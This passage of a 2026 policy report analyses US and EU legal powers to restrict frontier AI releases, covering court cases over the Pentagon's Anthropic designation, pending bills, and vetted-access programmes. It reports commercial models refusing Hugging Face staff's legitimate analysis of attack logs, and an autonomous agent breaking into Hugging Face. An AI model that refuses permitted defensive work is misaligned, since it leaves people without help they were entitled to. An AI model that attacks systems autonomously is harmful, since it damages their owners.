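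To block publication in advance, known as prior restraint, the government must meet a demanding standard from the *Pentagon Papers* case of 1971 by showing that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm. In 1979 a federal judge stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material. Mark and Scher think that an order classifying AI research would face this test, so officials might find it easier to keep a model off the market than to stop its developers from publishing how they built it.

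Licensing systems have to meet procedural conditions. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, required the censor to decide within a short, fixed time, to go to court itself if it wanted to suppress a film, and to bear the burden of proof. The *Bernstein* panel objected to the encryption rules partly because they set no firm deadlines and left officials almost unlimited discretion.

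The June order would have fared poorly under the *Freedman* rules because it applied "until further notice" and Commerce did not have to justify it to a judge. But those rules apply only to restrictions on protected expression, and a court could avoid them by holding that cutting off a hosted service regulates a product rather than speech. Commerce could also argue that Anthropic remained free to publish anything about the model.

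Open weights raise the First Amendment issue more directly, because the developer wants to publish them and the government wants to prevent that. Existing export rules mostly avoid the conflict because, according to Harvard Law Review, they exempt software already in wide circulation, an exception that reflects First Amendment values. A ban on an open-weight model before its release would therefore be a better test case than the Fable 5 order, though the government would have a stronger case if courts accepted Mark and Scher's view that weights are not speech.

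### Whether Congress granted the power

Federal agencies have only the powers that Congress gives them. Executive Order 14409 can't give them the power to ban models, so a binding designation needs a statute. The natural first argument in a challenge to an order like the June one is that using a hosted model may not be an export.

The challenger would probably also invoke the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). It requires an agency that claims a power of vast economic and political significance to point to clear authorisation from Congress, rather than an old or vague statutory phrase. Mark and Scher think this doctrine and other rules of administrative law mean Congress would have to pass new legislation before any agency could run an approval system for AI models.

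That seems right for a general licensing system, but less certain for a single order. Commerce could say that it restricted two models from one company for national security reasons, which Congress plainly had in mind when it wrote the export-control statute. Judges have traditionally read grants of national security power broadly. The challenger would reply that Commerce's reading of the statute covers every American chatbot with foreign users. A judge who agreed would have good reason to require clearer statutory language from Congress.

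A challenger could also argue that the statute delegates too much power to an agency. Congress must give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and TPAF (2026), a brief by the Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation in the Pentagon case, argued that the supply chain label lacked one. This argument rarely succeeds. The Supreme Court struck down two statutes on this ground in 1935 and has upheld very broad delegations since.

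A challenger also needs to direct its claims at the right official. The only claim that Anthropic lost outright in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California was that President Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers when he told every agency to stop using its products. The court found that Anthropic had cited procurement statutes only in passing and had not shown that the president lacked independent authority. Its claims against the agencies that carried out his instruction did much better, because federal law forbids agencies from imposing sanctions without legal authority.

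### Notice, evidence and secret findings

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking away liberty or property without due process of law. Bad publicity alone does not count as a loss of liberty. Under the stigma-plus doctrine, a company must show that the government both harmed its reputation and took away a legal right or status.

In August 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) applied this doctrine to Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors that the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company". The listing hurt Hesai's reputation and made it ineligible for certain government contracts, which together satisfied the doctrine. The June order would also satisfy it, because Anthropic could no longer supply its products without a licence, but a covered frontier model designation probably would not, since it takes away no right.

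A company that passes this test is usually entitled to some procedure before the government acts. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California summarised *Hesai* and earlier cases about groups listed as terrorist organisations as requiring the government to give notice, disclose the unclassified evidence it plans to use, and accept at least a written reply. The government can skip these steps in a real emergency, for example when a suspected terrorist group would move its money if warned.

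Anthropic says it saw no written evidence before the June order. Officials could plausibly claim an emergency, because anyone could use Fable 5 while the two sides exchanged letters, but comparable models stayed online, which weakens that claim. Even if an emergency justified shutting Fable 5 down on 12 June without a hearing, it is much harder to see why the government could not have put its evidence in writing by 20 June.

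Classified evidence makes a developer's reply less useful. In the terrorism cases, the government could show secret material to the judge privately while the organisation saw only the unclassified part. If a designation rested on the NSA's secret test, the developer might see little more than the conclusion to respond to. Officials could reduce this problem by showing the evidence to people with security clearances. This would have been plausible for Anthropic, which the Pentagon had granted a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

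A developer can also win on procedure and remain restricted. In *Hesai* and the terrorism cases, the D.C. Circuit sent the designations back to the agencies for a fairer process but left them in force in the meantime. Such a win could do very little for a developer whose model is out of date within months. Mark and Scher consider due process a minor obstacle to an approval system, provided the law makes clear what developers are entitled to and when that entitlement begins. They may underestimate the due process problems with the kind of emergency order that officials have used so far.

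### The supply chain risk designation

The Pentagon's decision in March 2026 to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" is the closest thing to a danger designation that has been tested in court. The label concerned the military's trust in a supplier rather than the safety of a model for public use, but both kinds of designation involve a national security finding about an AI company. The litigation over the label shows how differently judges can treat such a finding.

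The dispute began when the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Hegseth issued the formal label on 3 March. Three days later the Pentagon ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

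The formal label was much narrower than Hegseth's announcement. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges*, by the law firm Wiley, explains that the label did not stop contractors from using Claude in commercial work or in work for other federal agencies. The government later conceded that no statute supported the wider boycott. Anthropic nevertheless estimated that the measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

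The Pentagon relied on two statutes, which send challenges to different courts, and the courts reached opposite results.

| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Date of ruling | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can pose a risk | An "adversary" | Any person |
| Whether openly insisting on contract terms counts | No, because the statute concerns covert sabotage | Yes, because bad motives are not required |
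| Immediate action without a hearing | Unlawful, because the government showed no urgency | Lawful on urgent national security grounds |
| Result | Anthropic won all but one of its main claims | Anthropic lost, with one judge dissenting |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found the government's evidence weak. The only justification was a four-page memorandum that officials wrote after two of the three actions it was meant to support. In it, they warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation, but Lin found it undisputed that the company could not access its models once the Pentagon had deployed them. The statute also required Hegseth to consider less intrusive measures, but he had only asserted that none were available.

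The D.C. Circuit's majority took a broader view of both the statute and the Pentagon's judgment. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, explains that much depended on the word "manipulate", which the majority read to mean skilfully controlling something, with or without bad intent. The majority therefore asked only "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson, in dissent, thought Congress had meant deceptive acts by hostile people. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the law's legislative history also supports a narrower reading.

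The statutes' different wording explains part of the split, and judicial deference explains a good deal of it. When the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the label in April, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against wartime control of military technology, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That reasoning would help the government defend almost any danger designation, since every frontier model is hard to predict.

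On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that he skipped the notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending in mid-November. Morse expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). For now, the Pentagon can exclude Claude under one statute, although Lin rejected the label it imposed under the other.

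### Retaliation claims

A developer can argue that the government designated its model to punish it for its opinions. It has to show that it engaged in protected speech, that the designation would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the designation. The government can still win by proving that it would have designated the model anyway.

Lin concluded that the Pentagon's security rationale was a pretext, and Anthropic had unusually good evidence for this. Hegseth accused the company of "a master class in arrogance" in the announcement that imposed the penalty, and the official memorandum included complaints about its statements to the press. Officials also undercut their stated security concerns. Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security shortly before he labelled it a risk, and a senior official wrote that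 the two sides were "very close" to a deal the day after the label became final.

A retaliation claim over the June order would have been weaker. Commerce's letter concerned export licences, and Amazon's report and the later request to OpenAI would have helped the government show that it had reasons other than Anthropic's opinions. Lin distinguished an earlier Ninth Circuit case in which stray hostile comments did not undermine an order with legitimate security grounds. Anthropic's best evidence would have been the government's inconsistency, such as its decision to restore Mythos 5 before Fable 5.

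The risk of losing such a case may influence developers as much as the law itself. *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (Londono, 2026) argues that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits and so puts protected expression at risk. A developer that expects judges to defer to the government on national security has reason to stay quiet, even if it would probably win in court.

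### When the developer asks for the designation

The legal position is very different if Larch asks officials to declare its model too dangerous for general release. Courts do not appear to have ruled on such a case, but ordinary legal principles settle most of the questions it raises.

Larch itself could hardly sue, because it can waive its right to a hearing and would struggle to complain about a harm it had requested. The waiver has to be voluntary, however. The government generally may not make a company give up constitutional rights in return for a benefit, and TPAF argued that the Pentagon had imposed unconstitutional conditions of this kind. A developer that accepts a designation to get its products back online could argue that it never freely agreed.

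Only Congress can give an agency the power to ban a model, and Larch can't grant that power by asking officials to use it. This may not matter at first, because Larch needs nobody's permission to withhold its own product. But without a statute, officials could not hold Larch to the designation if it changed its mind, unless it had also signed a contract or they had some other power to use. The designation also could not bind anyone else, such as a rival with an equally capable model.

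Other people could still try to sue. A customer who lost access would have to show that the government caused the loss and that a court could remedy it. Both would be hard to show if Larch wanted to withhold the model anyway, because it could keep doing so after a judge struck down the designation. The customer's right to receive information would not help much either, because the Supreme Court's cases protect people who want to hear from a willing speaker, and Larch would no longer be willing.

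A security company that officials had kept off the list of trusted partners would have a better case, at least if Larch wanted to include it, but an equal-treatment claim would probably still fail if officials had a rational reason for excluding it. Outside researchers would have the strongest claim if the designation barred them from publishing what they knew about the model, because they had never agreed to any restrictions.

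Customers might do better to sue Larch. Many contracts excuse a supplier from delivering when a government order prevents it, but a court might not extend that excuse to a company that asked for the order.

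## Statutes that would create a formal power to restrict release

European Union (EU) law already lets officials make a developer take a general-purpose AI model off the market. As of December 2026, the United States had only bills and drafts. Some would let a cabinet secretary suspend a model in an emergency, and others would have officials check models before release. Any of these powers would resolve the main legal objection to the June order.

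### The European Commission's power to withdraw a model

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts the European Commission and its AI Office in charge of supervising general-purpose models. *Article 93* of the Act allows the Commission to ask a model's provider (the company that puts it on the market) to meet its ordinary duties under the Act, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

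These requests are enforceable. Under Article 101, a provider that ignores one faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum would be €1.2 billion. OpenAI, by contrast, would not have faced a fine for refusing the White House's request to limit GPT-5.6.

The Commission would normally start by requesting documents and information from the provider under Article 91 of the EU AI Act. The request must state its legal basis and purpose and set a deadline. If the response is not enough, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model, either itself or through independent experts. The office may then open a "structured dialogue" with the provider before the Commission requests a measure. If the provider offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case.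 Anthropic made similar promises to the US government in June, but in private talks with no set procedure.

Article 93 of the EU AI Act sets a looser standard for withdrawing a model than for reducing its risks. The Commission can ask a provider to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, but withdrawal only has to be "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably still expect strong evidence, since EU law generally requires measures to be proportionate. The power covers far more than hacking, because systemic risks include serious threats to public health and safety.

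Providers also have the procedural rights set out in the EU's general rules on product surveillance, according to a recital to the Act reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*. Those rules entitle a company to written grounds for a decision and normally at least ten working days to respond before it takes effect. Officials can skip the waiting period in urgent cases, so under EU rules Fable 5 might still have gone offline overnight, but Anthropic would have received the reasons in writing.

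Under the Act's original timetable, the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, a year after the developers' duties took effect. The Commission therefore could not have used Article 93 during the disputes over Mythos Preview and Fable 5. A withdrawal would apply only to the EU market, and the article doesn't limit how long it could last. A recall would be much less effective for an open-weight model.

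### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The American bill closest to Article 93 is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. Under section 8, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a frontier model after finding in writing that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). An order could cover a model's development and internal use as well as its deployment, so the Secretary could act before a launch. Commerce could also restrict American users directly, without relying on a rule about foreigners.

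The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) may set a lower bar for "imminent" than the word suggests. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of harm on the scale used in California's law. Read literally, the risk has to exist now, but the harm can be some way off. A model already on sale that materially raised the chance of a mass-casualty attack next year would qualify. A judge might still give "imminent" its ordinary meaning, so Congress should clarify the definition in the bill.

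The definition covers help with weapons, models that evade control, and models that commit serious crimes without meaningful human oversight. It therefore includes unprompted hacking, which the test in Executive Order 14409 leaves out. The bill excludes harm from information that people could get in similar form elsewhere, but other foundation models (large, adaptable AI models) don't count as an alternative source. So Anthropic could not have used this exclusion to argue that rival models found the same flaws as Fable 5. It might have made that argument under the weapons part of the definition, which covers only help that is "not publicly available".

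A provisional order, which would need only a preliminary determination, would lapse after about 45 days, according to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises bills. A final order would generally last up to 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it. The Attorney General could enforce either kind of order in the federal district court in Washington, which would have to handle the case quickly. A company that violated an order could face civil penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

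A single provisional order would have covered the whole June shutdown. Commerce would probably have struggled to justify a final order on the public evidence, because Amazon's demonstration fell far short of a billion-dollar attack. Anthropic's October draft had the opposite sequence and would have required Commerce to persuade a court before blocking a model.

### How the Secretary would learn of a danger

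The FRONTIER Act would rely on private auditors, which it calls independent verification organisations (IVOs), to find many of the dangers. An IVO would need a federal licence and would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry. It would assess whether, given the developer's precautions, a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. Sexton notes that an IVO would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours if it found an imminent catastrophic risk.

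An IVO could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate protections. It would have a defence if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This gives IVOs a good reason to be strict and partly addresses the worry that they would compete to offer the most lenient audit. Sexton still sees a danger that IVOs would rubber-stamp models because developers would pay them.

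Only "very large" developers would need an IVO to judge their safety practices. The July text defines these as companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. A start-up with a dangerous model could fall below both figures. The Secretary could still issue an order against it, but might not hear about the danger in time.

All frontier developers would have to report critical safety incidents, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that three of the four kinds of incident require no harm. For example, a developer would have to report losing control of a model even if the model did nothing destructive, but the Secretary could not suspend the model for that reason alone. It makes sense to require less evidence for a report than for a suspension, since an unnecessary report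 does little harm.

The bill defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. This threshold is harder to defend because officials could raise it by regulation but not lower it. If developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing power, as Anthropic expects, the emergency power might not cover those models until Congress amended the law.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

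Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. The Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence, order emergency action against AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). The bill would also require developers to report incidents and build the technical means to shut down, suspend or throttle their models, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

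The engineering duty could be as useful as the power to give orders. If developers had to build and test a range of controls in advance, officials could choose a milder measure than the June shutdown, such as slowing a service while its developer repaired a safeguard.

Developers of open-weight models could not comply with the duty. Applied strictly, it could stop American companies from publishing the weights of their most powerful models at all. That would restrict release far more than an occasional emergency order, and Congress ought to decide on it openly rather than let it follow from a technical requirement.

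### Approval and inspection before release

Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026 as part of what his news release called a "major AI safety package" (Targeted News Service). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the act would create a licensing system requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Of the US proposals, it comes closest to the drug-style approval that Kevin Hassett described in May. A bipartisan pair of senators, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, had already proposed a compulsory evaluation programme for advanced models in 2025, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025).

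The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally and before they offered them to customers. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. MONITOR would instead rely on independent verification organisations for the testing.

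Inspectors inside a company could see a model earlier than outside testers, and would be less likely to receive a less capable version or only a few days of access. But they would depend on daily cooperation from the staff they were judging, and might come to share the staff's outlook. Nuclear regulators face a similar problem with inspectors stationed at power plants, and rotate them partly for that reason.

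SAFE would go beyond decisions about individual models. Hashim and colleagues report that the Commerce Department's testing centre could require companies to limit how quickly capabilities grow and to keep "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". They think this would in effect let the centre ban fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties, which would give them a reason to be careful even after officials had approved a model.

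The draft would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost at once, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. Jacobs describes the emergency power as a way to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). During those 18 months, SAFE would work much like the FRONTIER Act, with a power to stop dangerous models but no routine government testing to find them.

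### State law and the Great American AI Act

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan published on 4 June. The draft would have established CAISI in law and created the system of independent auditors. But Sexton points out that neither this draft nor the FRONTIER Act requires anyone to decide, before a model reaches the public, whether to block it. The Foundation for American Innovation calls the Commerce Secretary's emergency power a "unique provision" of FRONTIER, which suggests the June draft had no equivalent.

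The draft attracted more attention for its effect on the states. It would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported, though it spared laws on how people use or deploy AI. State attorneys general could have helped enforce the federal rules. LawAI joked that "everyone hates" the draft and opposed its passage, but thought that a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

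Hashim and colleagues report that three later bills, Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, MONITOR and SAFE, would leave stronger state laws in place. A model that passed a federal review could therefore still face a tougher rule in California. Developers can identify a user's state more easily than a user's nationality, so a state restriction would be less likely than one based on nationality to shut down a service nationwide. Obernolte has not formally joined Trahan's revised bill, although she says the two are still talking.

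The table compares the main terms. FRONTIER's time limits come from the July version. A dash marks a point that press coverage and the sponsors' announcements leave unclear.

| Law or proposal | Who decides | Standard | Stage | Duration and review | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | "Necessary and appropriate" | On the market | No fixed limit; EU courts | Not applicable |
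| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary | Written finding of imminent catastrophic risk | Development, internal use or deployment | About 45 days, then up to 90, renewable; federal court in Washington | Revised version keeps stronger state laws |
| MONITOR Act | New regulator in the Commerce Department | — | Before release | — | Keeps stronger state laws |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Commerce Secretary | Federal safety standards; serious and immediate danger in emergencies | Before internal use or release | — | Keeps stronger state laws |
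| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | Potential for catastrophic harm | Once a system is running | — | — |
| Great American AI Act draft | Nobody has to decide on release | None for release | None for release | None for release | Overrides laws on AI development for three years |

None of the American proposals had become law by early December. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the July bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so sponsors will need to reintroduce any that do not pass before 3 January 2027.

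### The comparison with medicines, cars and nuclear power

Sexton argues for compulsory approval in a memo for Third Way. He says the United States vets medicines, cars and nuclear technology before they reach the public and should do the same for its most powerful AI models. A model that failed the review could not go on general release, though defenders of critical infrastructure might get it first. He answers the objection that this would give the government a veto by saying that it already has one and uses it without proper rules.

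Nuclear power is probably his best comparison. A reactor accident can hurt many people who never chose the risk, and nobody can fully reverse the harm. The same would be true of a pandemic started with a model's help. Regulators therefore have good reason to want evidence that a reactor is safe before it starts up, even though most reactors will never have a serious accident.

Drug approval is a less exact match. A company asks the FDA to approve a drug for a particular illness, and trials show how often the drug helps or harms patients. A general-purpose model has no single use, and its worst effects might come from a few criminals who would never appear in a trial. The FDA can weigh a drug's side effects against the disease it treats, whereas an AI regulator would have to weigh a small chance of catastrophe against the model's benefits in everything from legal drafting to cancer research.

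The comparison with cars works against Sexton's argument. American carmakers certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards, and regulators don't approve new cars before sale. Regulators test some cars, investigate defects and order recalls. This system is closer to Article 93 or FRONTIER's emergency power than to a licence. The comparison does support a weaker version of Sexton's case, in which the government sets binding standards and punishes companies that falsely claim to meet them.

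An approval system needs a rule for what happens when the agency misses its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a proposal under which CAISI would have to evaluate every frontier model but couldn't block any, and developers could launch if it missed its deadline. The institute concluded that the rule would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity. If a missed deadline counted as a refusal instead, understaffing at the agency would hold up developers' releases, and they would have a strong reason to lobby for a larger agency budget.

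### Capture, politics and delay

The Cato Institute opposes a drug-style system. It expects political interference, legal uncertainty and regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it oversees. It argues that an AI regulator could punish disfavoured companies by ordering extra reviews, and would be especially tempted to do so because people use AI to express opinions.

Licensing makes political punishment easier in one respect. Officials who want to hurt a company can delay its application, whereas an emergency power would require them to issue an order and defend it. A developer would find it hard to prove that an overworked agency had delayed on purpose. Strict deadlines would help, but only if the developer could release its model when the agency missed one.

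Regulatory capture could happen under any of these bills, since every regulator needs help from people who understand the models. It might be worse under licensing, because the largest companies can afford to comply and may favor rules that keep smaller rivals out. Sexton accepts that the rules must not deter responsible competitors, and that concentrating the decision in the executive branch would invite White House interference. Private auditors could be somewhat more independent of politics, but they would find it harder to get classified information.

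Delay is the easiest drawback to estimate. Sexton notes that developers release frontier models every few months, while FDA review can take years. Suppose again that two of 20 models are dangerous, and that each review takes 60 days. If every model has to wait for approval, the 18 harmless ones are delayed by a total of 1,080 days. If reviews follow release, the harmless models aren't delayed, but the two dangerous ones are available to the public for a total of 120 days. Either way, officials then have to decide what to do about the models they flag.

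The 120 days might be tolerable for a hosted model whose main danger is routine hacking, but would be far too long for open weights or a model that could help someone make a pathogen. This is a good argument for requiring approval only for the most dangerous capabilities and for open releases. A developer could also shorten the delay by submitting its model while still finishing the product built on it.

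Although Cato criticizes the FDA, it urges Congress to create a regime that is limited to significant risks and subject to constitutional checks. It argues that a statute can require technical grounds, published reasons and a chance to appeal. Cato and Third Way agree that Congress should replace the current arrangement. Their main disagreement is about whether a developer should need permission when nobody has found anything wrong with its model.

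### Temporary restriction with disclosure and court review

The Center for American Progress takes a position between these two. It accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model quickly, and says that even the June action against Mythos might have been legitimate. It proposes that Congress grant a clear but temporary power, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a way for Congress to override the decision. It describes the FRONTIER and Kill Switch bills as early attempts at parts of this proposal.

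A temporary power suits the evidence officials are likely to have, since one alarming report may justify a short hold but not a permanent ban. FRONTIER's separate provisional and final orders follow this logic.

Renewals could undo much of the benefit, because a provisional order followed by one 90-day order could outlast a model's commercial life. A judge should therefore demand stronger evidence at each renewal, and officials should have to say what the developer could change to get the order lifted. To help with both, the government could disclose within days the kind of danger, the tests it ran and its confidence in the result, while keeping secret any attack methods that work.

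Congressional override is the weakest of the proposed checks. The Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress cannot cancel an executive decision simply by voting against it. An override would have to be a new law, which the president could veto, so Congress would usually need two-thirds of both houses. Congress could create a more useful check by making orders expire after a fixed period unless it passed a law to extend them.

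The proposal's most important provision may be that these protections would apply "regardless of the authority used". If Congress passed a careful emergency statute but left the export-control rules alone, officials could still send a developer an "is informed" letter, and might well prefer to because the new safeguards would not apply.

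## How restricted access works and how it ends

In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each withheld a frontier model from the public while letting selected organisations use it. Two of these restrictions lasted 13 days, and none of the three had a fixed end date when it began.

### Choosing the users

Anthropic itself chose the first outside users of Claude Mythos Preview. The launch partners in its programme, Project Glasswing, included cloud providers, security companies, a bank and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic said it wanted to give defenders "a head start". About 50 organisations had access to the model in the first weeks.

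On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations, in over 15 countries and in industries such as power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic looked for organisations whose software many others depend on, and estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing organisations this way is a sensible use of a few places, because a repair to a widely used program protects everyone who installs it.

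With GPT-5.6, the government had a say over individual customers. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company began with a small group of partners at the government's request and had told officials about their participation. The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026) reports that the government approved each name. Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026) reports that OpenAI described the process as sharing names and getting feedback. These accounts differ on how formal the approval was, but the effect was probably the same. The government had forced a competitor's models offline two weeks earlier, so OpenAI had little reason to insist on a customer that officials disliked.

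Google restricted Gemini 4 Argon by its own decision on 30 September and voluntarily gave the US government early access, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. The first users came from its Fairwind Program, which Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* describes as a trusted group of Google Cloud customers, government agencies and cybersecurity partners. A hospital that rents its computing from Amazon might need the model just as much but would have to qualify some other way.

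### What the users may do

Glasswing partners may use Mythos Preview only for cybersecurity. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* sets more detailed terms. Members may simulate attacks that the target has authorised, analyse malicious software, and reverse-engineer programs (take them apart to see how they work). They may do so only for defence or academic research.

A member organisation may give access only to its own security, incident-response or penetration-testing teams. Each user must log in individually with phishing-resistant authentication, and the organisation must track which employees have access and how they use it.

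The strict login rules make sense because approved users often get a more dangerous product than the public does. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that vetted defenders received Argon without its usual guardrails. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that OpenAI also offered approved organisations versions of GPT-5.6 with relaxed safeguards. These developers rely on knowing their customers where they would otherwise rely on filters, so a criminal would gain much more from stealing a partner's account than from opening a public one.

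Developers can also monitor the users they have approved. During the GPT-5.6 preview, classifiers checked answers as the model wrote them. In higher-risk cases, OpenAI's system could pause an answer while a larger model read the conversation. A flagged request could also lead to a review of the account's other conversations. OpenAI could then suspend or ban the user.

Under these controls, the developer can see what the model found but not what the partner did next. A partner that reports a flaw would look much the same in the logs as one that secretly sells it, so the developer still has to trust the organisations it admits.

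### How the three restrictions ended

| | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.6 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who imposed the limit | Anthropic | OpenAI, at the White House's request | Google |
| Start | 7 April 2026 | 26 June 2026 | 30 September 2026 |
| Outside users | About 50 organisations, then about 150 more | About 20 organisations at first | A vetted group of unclear size |
| Time until general release | 63 days, for a successor with stronger safeguards | 13 days | 13 days |
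| What ended it | Anthropic's decision to release Fable 5 | Government approval | Google's decision |

Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview, to the public on 9 June, but Mythos Preview itself was still restricted at the end of September. Defenders who wanted these abilities without the public model's safeguards still needed special permission.

OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to everyone on 9 July after the administration approved a broad release, as Quartz (2026) reported. Federal agencies had been evaluating the model until then, but it is unclear what they learned. The request may have delayed the release by less than the full 13 days, because OpenAI had planned two more weeks of human testing before the launch, according to Roytburg and Nolan.

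Google would make Argon generally available only once it judged the model robust enough (Schenck, 2026, *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*). It planned to give paying customers access first and set no date for general release (Kanchwala, 2026, *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders*). On 13 October, Google's chief AI architect announced that the model was available to everyone (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*).

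### Grounds for lifting a restriction

Better safeguards are the most natural reason to lift a restriction, since they deal with the danger directly. Anthropic said on 2 June that general release would have to wait for them. But strong safeguards can block the people they are meant to help. When an autonomous agent broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, the company's staff asked commercial AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. The models refused because the material contained real attack commands. Hugging Face finished the job on its own machines with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model (Commey, 2026, *Who Does Withholding Delay?*). General release therefore doesn't always give defenders the access they need. Commey suggests an emergency mode that developers could unlock for responders they had identified in advance.

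Officials could also wait until defenders had repaired the most important software. This would fit the purpose of a head start, but defenders will never finish, because each stronger model finds flaws that earlier ones missed. Commey proposes tying the head start to milestones such as tested patches and coverage of the open-source programs that other software depends on. These would be much easier to check than a general claim that infrastructure was ready.

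A fixed expiry date is the most predictable option and the hardest for a slow agency to abuse. However, the restriction might expire while safeguards are still weak. Letting officials extend it if they have new evidence, as the Atlantic Council proposes for emergency orders, would reduce that risk.

The remaining possibility is that rivals catch up. Once anyone can download an equally capable model, holding back the original does little to stop a determined attacker. Developers and officials don't control when this happens, so it limits how long a restriction is useful.

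### How much time a restriction can buy

In October 2026 the best open-weight model for hacking was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) found that it scored about as well as the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

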